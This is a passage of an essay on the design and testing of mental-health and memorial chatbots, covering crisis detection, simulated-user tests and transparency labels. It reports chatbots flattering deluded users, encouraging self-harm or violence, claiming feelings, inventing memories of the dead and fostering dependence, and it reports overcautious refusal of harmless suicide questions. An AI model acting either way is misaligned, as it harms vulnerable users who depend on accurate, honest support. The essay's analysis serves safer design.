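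Osler explains the case with distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain to tools and other people. The standard illustration is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up in his notebook what other people would remember. In Osler's account, Sarai was partly a notebook, in which Chail developed and stored his plans, but it also seemed to be someone. People check what is real with each other, as when someone who hears a ringing noise asks their partner whether they hear it too. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can answer such a question, and it answers at once and usually says yes, which makes a private belief feel shared. A mourner who believes that her father is sending her messages through a deadbot would face the same danger, because the deadbot would agree with her in his voice.

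*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% credited the user or the conversation with grand significance. In 21.2%, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. These messages tended to come before longer stretches of conversation, though they could be either a cause or a result of the user's involvement.

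The researchers checked by hand every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts towards others, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. These rates can't be generalised to ordinary users, because the people studied came forward after something had gone badly wrong. Most of the chats were also with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

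The logs also don't prove that agreement made anyone's delusions worse. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that radio and television have long shaped what people's delusions are about without necessarily causing them. To show harm, researchers would need to know how the person would have fared with a different reply, and the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often fails. Clinicians usually take a middle course. They respond to the fear or excitement and gently ask about other explanations but, unlike a sycophantic model, don't endorse the belief.

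It is unclear whether users would accept a less agreeable chatbot. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study rated honesty about uncertainty as more important than warmth, and rejected sycophancy more firmly than any other behaviour. But Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that users protested when OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, and that the company promised to make it warmer. Osler adds that most companies profit from engagement, which gives them a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable.

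### The cost of withholding help

Controlled trials suggest that chatbots help some people despite these errors, and that a chatbot designed to decline to discuss feelings would deprive them of that help.

Dartmouth College's Therabot was the first generative therapy chatbot to go through a clinical trial. Of 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating problems, 106 used it, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average. Depression often eases with time, so some of that fall would have happened anyway, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot's users improved more than the waiting group on all three conditions. According to DHInsights' *Human-guided AI therapy bot can improve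 mental health care* (2025), its makers still cautioned that such tools are far from ready for use without supervision.

Results across many trials are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of 1,301 people and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The paper found essentially no benefit for anxiety in eight studies of 1,161 people. Suhas and colleagues cite another pooled analysis, of 18 trials, in which small gains on both conditions had largely disappeared three months later.

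*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year.

A common criticism of these trials is that comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can't show whether the AI itself helps or whether people improve because someone is paying attention to them. This is a serious flaw if the question is how good the technology is. It matters less if the question is whether to withhold the chatbot from people who would otherwise get nothing, since a waiting list is close to what they have now. (People on a waiting list may put off looking for other help, though, which would flatter the chatbot.)

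A bigger problem is that the evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm come from different people using different products. The trials mostly tested purpose-built tools and, as Varadarajan and colleagues note, tended to leave out people at high risk. The worst reports of harm concern general chatbots and people who were already very unwell. Nor can anyone yet calculate the net effect. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that identified 22 kinds of harm from chatbots in mental health, but concluded that it is still unclear how often fabrication and sycophancy occur or how much they affect users.

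Therabot's results therefore don't justify leaving a suicidal person alone with a general chatbot. But general chatbots shouldn't simply stop responding either, because people in crisis already use them. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16.3% of participants said that AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If a chatbot ended the conversation whenever suicide came up, these people would lose the only place where they had been willing to mention it.

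## Designing for consequences

Before release, developers need a way to help people in crisis without alarming everyone who is sad. They first work out which errors would be worst, then decide what the software may generate, plan for the dangers that remain, and test whether the plan works.

### Ranking the errors

Published lists help a team foresee errors it would not think of by itself. One is Chandra and colleagues' list of 19 harmful behaviours. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) provides another. The study simulated 157,054 conversation turns with four models, based on real cases of harm, and sorted the harmful replies into 15 patterns. These include "empathy without discernment" and "refusal without engagement", which a team that worries only about false or offensive output would miss.

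The team then needs a scale of severity. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) has one with five levels: likely death or irreversible harm, major decline, reversible harm, mild discomfort or wasted time, and no foreseeable harm. Most errors by a meeting summariser cause mild discomfort or wasted time, the fourth level. The rubric also rates how likely the user is to act on the content. An urgent, authoritative instruction with no alternatives scores above 80%, and a hedged suggestion between 21% and 50%. Wording therefore changes the risk even when the advice is the same. For example, "Sell the house" in a dead father's voice is more dangerous than an assistant's list of three options that includes selling.

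The expected harm from an error depends on its severity, whether the user notices it, and whether anyone can undo it. The EU's AI Act, in the official text published by the Council of the EU, counts psychological harm as harm. One test for adding a use to the Act's high-risk list is also how easily people can reverse the outcome. Under *Article 7.2(i)*, as quoted by myctrl.tools, outcomes that damage health "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

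A ranking for a deadbot might look like this. The severity ratings are illustrative, with 1 as the worst.

| Error | Severity | Does the user notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a suicidal widower that his wife is waiting for him | 1 | Perhaps too late | No |
| Inventing a mother's burial wishes | 2 | Rarely | Not after the funeral |
| Inventing a reason why a father was angry | 3 | Rarely | Partly |
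| Inventing a childhood picnic | 3 or 4 | Sometimes | Partly, if a relative hears of it |
| Using the wrong endearment | 4 | At once | Yes |

Ranking errors by complaints would nearly reverse this order, because people complain only about errors they notice. A team that works through its complaints will fix the endearments first and may never hear about the burial.

### Quoting, composing and inventing

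Suppose a daughter asks a deadbot whether her father ever forgave his brother Paul, and the only relevant record is a 2009 email in which he said he missed the old days with Paul. The software could quote the email and give its date. It could summarize the email and add that the records don't mention forgiveness. Or it could invent an answer: "Of course I forgave him. We talked it through that Christmas."

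Quoting is the safest because the words are his and the daughter can interpret them herself. Composing is riskier because a small change of wording can turn a statement about missing someone into one about forgiving them. With invention, nothing limits how wrong the answer can be.

Developers usually rely on retrieval for composing. The software splits the letters, messages and transcripts into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the daughter's question the same way, finds the closest passages and puts them in the model's prompt with an instruction to answer only from them.

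Each step can fail. The search may overlook an email in which her father called Paul by a childhood nickname, or find one about another Paul. The model may add claims that aren't in the passages it receives, as the news-summarising browsers sometimes did. An instruction to stick to the source is a weak safeguard, as Rebecca Nolan found with the bot of her father. A second model that compares each claim in the draft reply with the passages and removes anything they don't support is a better one, although it will also make mistakes.

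Checking a system's output cannot correct the records it draws on. If most of a man's surviving emails come from the year of his divorce, a system that is faithful to them will make him sound bitter about marriage, even if it only quotes them.

When the records don't contain the answer, the software should decline to give one. To decide how sure it needs to be, suppose that a right answer is worth g to the user, a wrong one costs h, declining is worth nothing, and q is the chance that the answer is right. Answering is then better on average if

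q × g > (1 − q) × h, which means q > h / (g + h)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the software should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For a favourite recipe, where a mistake spoils one dinner, the threshold could be lower. If a wrong answer about burial wishes does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%, and in practice the software should only quote source material.

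The rule works only if the software can estimate q, and language models are often overconfident. Users also push back. If the daughter writes "You must remember, Dad", a sycophantic model may produce a memory it had just declined to invent, so the check has to cover every reply.

A team can also rule out some errors by narrowing the product's purpose. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew describes a tool from Spring Health, an American company that sells mental health care to employers and health plans. The tool helps people organise their thoughts before their first therapy session, and connects them with a clinician at any hour if it detects risk. Because it doesn't conduct therapy, it avoids the errors it could make in that role.

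### The arithmetic of rare events

Some users of any product for people in distress will be in danger, however narrow the product's purpose. Suppose a service has 100,000 weekly users and 150 of them show signs of suicidal thinking, which matches the 0.15% share OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that catches 92% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 138 of the 150 and miss 12. It would also flag about 1,000 other people, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

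Most of the detector's flags would be wrong, more because the danger is rare than because the detector is weak. For half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag only 0.14% of the people who are not in danger, about a seventh of the assumed rate.

Test results can hide this. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports a system whose crisis warnings were right 96% of the time, and concludes that a warning almost certainly means a real risk. But the paper also reports 938 high-risk samples, an 80.7% detection rate and a 3.05% false-alarm rate, which together imply that about half of the test samples were high-risk. Among the 100,000 users, where high-risk people are much rarer, the same system would flag 121 people correctly and about 3,000 wrongly, so about 4% of its warnings would be right.

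Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, do make this kind of adjustment. They tested a crisis filter built by their employer, Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, and on 794 messages from a dataset published by NVIDIA. They calculate that if 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of the filter's flags would be correct, based on its results on the simulated messages. They conclude that a person should review the flags. If only 0.15% of messages were crises, the rates they measured imply that a smaller share of flags would be correct.

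| Detector | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 138 | 12 | 1,000 | 12% |
| Verily's filter, simulated messages | 149 | 1 | 800 | 16% |
| Verily's filter, NVIDIA's messages | 147 | 3 | 14,100 | 1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, simulated messages | 63 | 87 | 100 | 39% |

OpenAI's model raises few false alarms but misses more than half of the people in danger. Verily's filter misses hardly anyone but raises many more false alarms on messages from another source. The simulated messages were also easy to tell apart, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, while the non-crisis messages concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. A detector in a grief product will probably do worse, because it has to distinguish a widower who wants to die from the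 many who write that they want to be with their wives.

The table also treats each person as one case, but these tests scored single messages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 messages in a week has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A team that sets a target for false alarms should say whether the target applies to messages, conversations or people.

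### A graduated response

Since seven in eight flagged people are not in danger, the response to a flag must do little harm when the flag is wrong. Ending the conversation does not meet this requirement. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that when a chatbot has seemed understanding and then suddenly stops, the person can feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help elsewhere. They base this on counselling theory and users' reports, not on an experiment, but the harm is plausible enough to count against ending conversations when a thousand people a week would be cut off by mistake.

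Asking a question is a much milder step. Suppose the chatbot kindly asks everyone it flags whether they are thinking about suicide, and that 70% of the people in danger say yes, along with 2% of the others, perhaps as a joke or through a misunderstanding. About 97 people in danger and 20 others would then say yes. People in danger would make up 83% of this group, compared with 12% of everyone flagged. At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing all the flags would take a person about 190 hours a week, while reviewing only the confirmed ones would take about 20. Research on suicide screening has generally found that asking directly does not put the idea into people's heads.

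The stronger responses can then wait for stronger evidence.

| What the software has seen | What it does | Cost if the person is not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous sentence | Responds to the grief and asks what the person means, including whether they are thinking of suicide | An awkward question |
| Suicidal thoughts without a plan, or several weaker signs | Names a crisis line and offers to help write to someone the person trusts | An unneeded suggestion |
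| A plan or an intention to act | Drops every other subject, asks whether the person is alone and can get away from the means, and offers a human at once | An interrupted conversation |
| An attempt under way | Urges the person to call emergency services and alerts a human who can act | Strangers at the door and a loss of trust |

In this example, 41 people in danger say no when asked, and the detector misses another 12. The system should therefore not return to normal after a denial. The chatbot can continue the conversation, keep checking for signs of danger and show everyone a way to reach help. The 12 people the detector missed depend entirely on the chatbot's ordinary replies, so those have to be safe too.

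When a limit does apply, Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot slow down without stopping, acknowledge the feeling, say plainly that a safety rule restricts the subject, and take responsibility for the limit so that the person doesn't feel at fault. It would then offer two to four choices, such as drafting a message to a friend, and make clear that the person can come back. Nobody has tested the procedure, and they warn that its extra steps might prolong a dangerous conversation. It suits the rows with lower danger better than the last two, where a short, direct reply matters more.

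If a widower tells a deadbot simulating his wife that he wants to be with her, "I want that too" may be a good imitation of her, but it could lead him to kill himself. The software should ask about suicide in its own voice, not hers. Asking in her voice could do more harm, because a man who wants to join her may take her concern as a sign that she is still there. The interruption breaks the illusion for the many users who only miss their wives, so it should be brief and leave them free to resume.

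### Testing with simulated users

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test for chatbots that may talk to suicidal people. Most of the team work at Spring Health. They wrote 100 personas under clinicians' guidance, 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. A language model plays each persona in two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long. Many of the simulated users lose patience and leave.

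Another model then judges each conversation in five areas: whether the chatbot notices a possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, talks supportively and respects the limits of an AI. The judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each area. The first failure it finds sets the rating, so the developer learns what went wrong. A miss counts as "high potential for harm", while a false alarm counts only as "suboptimal". This weighting makes sense if a false alarm leads the chatbot to ask a question, but not if it leads to a lockout or a call to the police.

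VERA-MH provides much less evidence about false alarms than about misses, since only 20 of its 200 conversations involve a persona at no risk. A chatbot that raised false alarms in 1% of such conversations would have an 82% chance of raising none in those 20. A team building a chatbot for mourners should add several hundred conversations with people who are grieving and sometimes use alarming words but are not in danger.

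*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the judge against six Spring Health clinicians, who rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the judge scored 0.81 with their majority view. However, the four models tested as judges identified only 77% to 85% of the replies that the clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. The judge also rated the chatbot as failing, in half the conversations, to ask properly whether the person was suicidal or unsafe, which is the first step of a graduated response.

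The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians' ratings of how openly these users disclosed their distress matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, and people who only hint at distress are the hardest to recognise. VERA-MH is also in English, starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones, and does not assess anything outside the text, such as a pop-up or a human stepping in.

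Mathew reports that Spring Health's own tool first scored 76 out of 100 and rose to 82 after the company improved the guidance people receive while waiting for a clinician. The test was useful for finding that weakness, but Spring Health helped write the test and sells the tool. Belli and colleagues also acknowledge that any developer could tune a chatbot to the test's personas, because they are public.

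### What an automated judge overlooks

Automated judges make frequent testing affordable, but they disagree most about the qualities that matter in emotional support. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate 3,000 chatbot messages from mental health, companion and coaching conversations. The three agreed well on whether a crisis was present (0.80) but poorly on empathy (0.24). Google's model rated its own company's messages almost a point higher on a five-point scale than the other two did. It also gave full marks to a warm reply to a user who was holding blades, although the reply didn't direct the user to help or involve the parent who was there.

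The usual remedy is to average the judges' scores, but that only dilutes such a mistake. Keeman and Keeman instead compared the judges with a psychologist's ratings, weighted each judge separately on each quality, and trained a smaller open model on the result. The model runs on an organisation's own computer, so private conversations can stay there.

The new judge, aipsy-judge, detects 92% of crises and tends to raise too many alarms. But it detects only 49% of all failures. About 80% of the failing messages it misses involve boundaries, as when a chatbot encourages someone to depend on it. It also has trouble distinguishing real attentiveness from warm but empty validation, because all three models used to train it have the same trouble. These slow harms are probably more common than crises in a product that someone talks to every evening. A memorial chatbot could therefore pass this judge's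 evaluation while gradually drawing a widow away from her friends.

The reference is also weak because it rests on the ratings of one psychologist, who helped design the scoring and rated only about 11 messages for how well they handled a crisis. Keeman and Keeman say the judge should screen conversations for human review, not certify products.

### Why single replies are a poor test

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether the way people reveal their distress affects how assistants reply. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as sleeping badly. In one version all five cues came in the last message, and in the other they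 came one at a time. Two of the support workers then set the minimum acceptable reply for each of nine scenarios, on a scale from no acknowledgement, through empathy and suggestions of help, to putting safety before the task.

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
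| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response either way. Many of the failing replies were kind but too weak. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the standard usually required more. Peart and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off and without the finished apps' extra safeguards, so the apps may do better.

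A system that judges each message separately can miss danger that is apparent only from several cues together. If each cue is three times as common among people in danger as among others, one cue raises the chance of danger from 0.15% to 0.45%, which hardly justifies a reaction. Five independent cues multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance to about 27%. Cues such as bad sleep and poor appetite tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above that for any one cue. The software should therefore keep a running estimate over the whole conversation, and testers should try disclosing the same facts in different ways.

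Other tests of long conversations support this. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covered nine chatbots and found that risk typically built up over several turns. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built on clinicians' scenarios about adolescents, also scores missed chances to help, because counting refusals doesn't show whether a model recognises a risk that emerges gradually. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinicians placed the start of the risk at the same turn in only 61.3% of conversations, so a fair test should check whether the chatbot noticed the risk in time, without requiring it to do so at an exact turn.

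### Testing after release

Real users say things that simulated personas do not. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages.

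A language model searched the conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and clinicians read the ones it flagged that the classifier had not. They confirmed 80 missed cases. In 77 of them the chatbot, Ash, had offered crisis resources, which supports having two safeguards that fail in different ways. The other three involved self-harm, and in one the user later thanked Ash because the urge had passed.

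This search could find only what the judging model had flagged, so clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The judging model had flagged 11, so about half of its flags were right. That share should be higher in a mental health app than in a general chatbot, because such cases are more common there. Finding no failures in 600 conversations shows only that they probably occur in fewer than one in 200. Showing that a product meets a limit of one severe harm in 100,000 conversations takes far more evidence, so auditing has to continue for as long as the product is on sale.

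### The cost of caution

A common objection to all this is that it makes tools cold or useless, and results for Ash show that the worry is reasonable. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk, to Ash and several general models. Ash directly answered 5% of the very low-risk questions, while the three GPT-5 models answered all of them. On a separate set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for the general models. A bereaved mother who asks Ash a harmless factual question about suicide may get no direct answer and conclude that the subject is forbidden.

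Caution conflicts less with warmth when it is specific. A rule against inventing a dead mother's burial wishes doesn't stop a chatbot from talking with her daughter about how much she misses her. A graduated response starts with a question, which many people would take as a sign of care. The support workers who helped Peart and colleagues expected only a gentle suggestion of help for mild signs of depression, but a stronger response in the other eight scenarios. Developers may choose a blanket refusal to discuss suicide, even when it serves users badly, because it is easier to build and to defend after something goes wrong.

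A deadbot that says it doesn't know is less absorbing than one that always has a story, so some users will still move to a product that invents freely. Design can't prevent this loss, so a company can either accept it or lobby for rules that also bind its competitors.

### Products that should not be offered

Sometimes the ranking shows that no design is good enough, because a severe error is hard to notice, impossible to undo and too frequent even after every safeguard. The clearest example is a simulation of a dead parent for a young child, who has few memories to check its stories against and may grow up with little else to remember the parent by. A deadbot for someone already suicidal over the death of the person it simulates is nearly as clear an example, though a company will often not know that it has such a customer.

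The best argument against withholding such products is that people will make their own. Many of Li and Lan's interviewees already used a general chatbot to simulate conversations with the dead. If careful companies leave the market, mourners may be left with tools that have no records to quote from and no procedure for handling a crisis.

Some adults would improvise without a careful product, which is a reason to offer them one, but it doesn't justify every feature. A company can refuse to sell a simulation of a dead father that makes up memories and still sell a product that plays his voicemails on request and lets his daughter search his letters by asking a question.

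## Transparency and what it can prevent

Lawmakers usually respond to chatbots that people confide in by requiring a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, and several jurisdictions now have such a rule. A mourner who knows she is talking to an AI may still not know which of a deadbot's statements come from her father's letters, how uncertain the rest are, or who earns money when she keeps talking. People use "transparency" for all four kinds of information, but each prevents different mistakes.

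### Four kinds of transparency

Disclosure helps people who would otherwise mistake AI output for something real. A cousin who receives a forwarded clip of a dead uncle's voice may take it for an old recording, and a label on the clip can prevent that. The label doesn't help the daughter who uploaded the uncle's messages to make the bot, because she already knows the voice is AI-generated. Even people who know nothing about a particular chatbot usually recognise it as one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot. Afterwards, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI, whether or not they had seen a label.

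The daughter lacks provenance, the record of where a particular statement came from. As Ward points out, true and invented statements look alike in a chat window, so she can't tell them apart by reading more carefully.

Confidence is harder to convey. When people say how sure they are, listeners reasonably take it into account. According to *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, a chatbot's expressions of confidence may depend more on sycophancy and on consistency with its earlier statements than on accuracy. If the daughter asks "Are you sure, Dad?" and the bot says yes, she has learned very little. She would learn more from the number of letters that support the statement. Confidence is also separate from provenance. A sentence quoted from a letter has perfect provenance even if her father was lying to spare someone's feelings. A guess that he would have liked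 his new granddaughter may be nearly certain despite having no source.

The fourth kind covers what the company has instructed the system to do, how the company earns money, and who can read the conversations. Users may guess these from the bot's tone. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that some participants expected stronger privacy protection from a chatbot that seemed empathic, and a few assumed that its developers would take particular care of users' information. Warm wording is not evidence of either. In Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo explains that companion platforms do not have the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have.

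### One reply in three forms

Suppose a man asks a simulation of his mother why she gave up nursing, and it replies: "My back couldn't take another winter on the ward. I missed the patients, though. Your father begged me to stay, but I'd made up my mind." The first sentence comes from a letter. The model inferred the second from Christmas cards she kept sending to two former patients and made up the third.

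He can only compare an unmarked reply with what he remembers, and if he was six when she left nursing, he has no memories to compare it with.

A general notice above the chat, such as "This is an AI and may make mistakes", lets him decide how far to trust the reply as a whole. He still can't tell that the letter is real and his father's pleading is not, so he has to doubt both or neither. Evidence on deepfakes (AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did) suggests that general warnings make people doubt real and fake material alike. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. A general warning that deepfakes exist made viewers less sure of his guilt even when the video was a genuine recording of an actor, and it did not make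 them more likely to recognise a fake.

In the third form, each statement has its own mark.

| Statement | Mark | What the son can do |
|---|---|---|
| "My back couldn't take another winter on the ward." | Her letter, 3 March 1998 | Open the letter and read the rest |
| "I missed the patients, though." | Inferred from cards to two former patients | Look at the cards and judge the inference |
| "Your father begged me to stay, but I'd made up my mind." | Nothing in her records | Ignore it, or ask his father |

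He can now tell his sister accurately what their mother wrote. But the third mark is a poor substitute for leaving the sentence out, because he has already read it and may one day forget where it came from. Marks are therefore best suited to quotations and inferences, and software should leave out claims about the past that it can identify as baseless.

Marks can also be wrong. A bot might make 1,000 statements about the past, 300 of them unsupported, and the software might wrongly credit 30 of those 300 to the records. A son who believes only the statements marked as his mother's would then accept 30 inventions instead of up to 300, but he would probably believe those 30 more firmly. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) concluded that a label can affect how people process content as soon as they see it, so an incorrect one may mislead them before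 they have judged the content. A link to the actual letter would let the son catch some of the wrong marks.

### Whether disclosure makes a product safe

Disclosure makes a product safe only if users see the notice, understand it, remember it when it matters, and that knowledge protects them.

People see a prominent notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% recalled the label afterwards. Some may have been guessing, since 29.5% of the people who saw no label also remembered one. Allowing for guesses at that rate, about 97% noticed the label. Far fewer people would notice a line in the terms of service, and users may stop noticing a banner over months of daily use.

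Understanding is less certain, because people have to believe a notice as well as read it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 people received a specific warning that the video they were about to see was a deepfake, and 52 of them accepted afterwards that it was. A notice can also be clear but omit the relevant risk. For example, "this is an AI" does not warn people that the system invents childhood memories.

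It is hard for users to keep in mind that they are talking to a program, even after a notice tells them so. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a tension between knowing that a chatbot is programmed and still attributing intentions to it. In the Boulder study, participants started typing to "grandpa" even when the bot spoke about him in the third person. The chatbot's replies often work against the notice, and a user may see such replies every evening after reading the notice only once. *Generative Confidants* (2026) examined transcripts of people using general assistants for emotional support. In eight participants' chats, the assistant claimed to be present or to have feelings, with lines such as "I feel this in my bones".

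Transparency fails most clearly at the last step, when people believe a warning but still rely on the fake. Of the 52 people who accepted that the official's confession was fake, 28 still concluded from it that he was guilty. Across all three of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, 129 people received a warning and believed that their video was fake, and 64 of them relied on it anyway. The warnings did reduce the fake's influence. In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw it without a warning judged the official guilty because of it, compared with 47.1% of those who received the specific warning. Because the official was fictional, the researchers can't rule out that some participants treated the video as part of the story they had been asked to judge.

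Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with 1,250 people and a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. They warned participants only that the content was "likely to be false", so it was reasonable for people to give the accusation some weight.

Sycophancy seems to resist warnings more than false facts do. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three:

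- The chatbot is an AI.
- It may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- It may agree with users even when they are wrong, and this has been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and their inclination to use it again. But no banner reliably changed how far participants thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment also can't show how much the flattery changed their views, although earlier studies found that it has an effect.

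Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect what people think of the AI, while flattery may work by making them feel understood, a feeling none of the warning banners changed. A deadbot influences people in both ways. A warning might make a son doubt the deadbot's claim that his father begged his mother to stay, but it would probably do much less to weaken the effect of a sentence like "You were right not to visit".

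### Distrust without protection

Distrust of AI does not prevent it from influencing people either. For *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited the summaries to be positive or negative, sometimes contradicting the reviews.

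On average, the AI summary moved people's opinion of a product 0.64 points in its direction. They ranked it as more helpful than the human reviews only 15.6% of the time, although it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28% of cases. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries affect them.

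The gap between which source people found more helpful and which swayed them more may be smaller than it looks. People read the summary first, so it had the most room to sway them, and reviews that confirmed it would then sway them very little, even if they would have been just as persuasive on their own. Someone could therefore reasonably call the reviews more helpful even though the summary had swayed them more. The study also didn't test labels, and people probably care less about a dog leash than about a parent. Still, it is a useful warning against assuming that a mourner is safe because she says the bot makes things up.

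The study also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on people's attitudes. The summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. A tool that answers questions from a family's letters could therefore show the relevant passage before its own summary.

### Reminders

In New York, companion chatbots must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Campos-Castillo and the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argue against relying on these reminders in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

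Their first objection is that people who are attached to chatbots already know they aren't human. Their second is that this knowledge can strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't a person who might judge them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them. Interviews in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) support the point about judgment. One user of the companion app Replika found it easier to open up "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". However, nobody in these interviews was reacting to a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

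Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminding users a companion is artificial could cause distress. Some users take comfort in a companion and are already sad that it is artificial, so a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone. In the worst case, a person who is told that the companion can't be reached in this world may want to die to join it. They cite a young person who died by suicide after writing in a final message that they wanted to join a chatbot in its reality.

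This fear is especially relevant to deadbots, because a widower may already want to join his wife. But it rests on individual cases and research on how users feel. The experiments with labels found neither the benefit lawmakers hope for nor the harm the two researchers fear. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label left people's warmth towards the chatbot practically unchanged, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people felt just as cared for with the label. Both studies lasted one conversation, and neither recruited people who were grieving or attached to the chatbot. Average results can also hide serious distress in a few people.

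Until someone tests how bereaved users respond to reminders that a bot is software, developers have good reason not to send them at fixed intervals. A reminder at the start or end of a conversation is less likely to interrupt a confession. If a widower hints at suicide, asking him about it is more urgent than reminding him what the bot is. Reminders may also help people who have begun to believe that the bot is conscious, since they, unlike other users, no longer know what it is. But people with delusions often don't respond to contradiction.

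### Emotional plausibility and emotional truth

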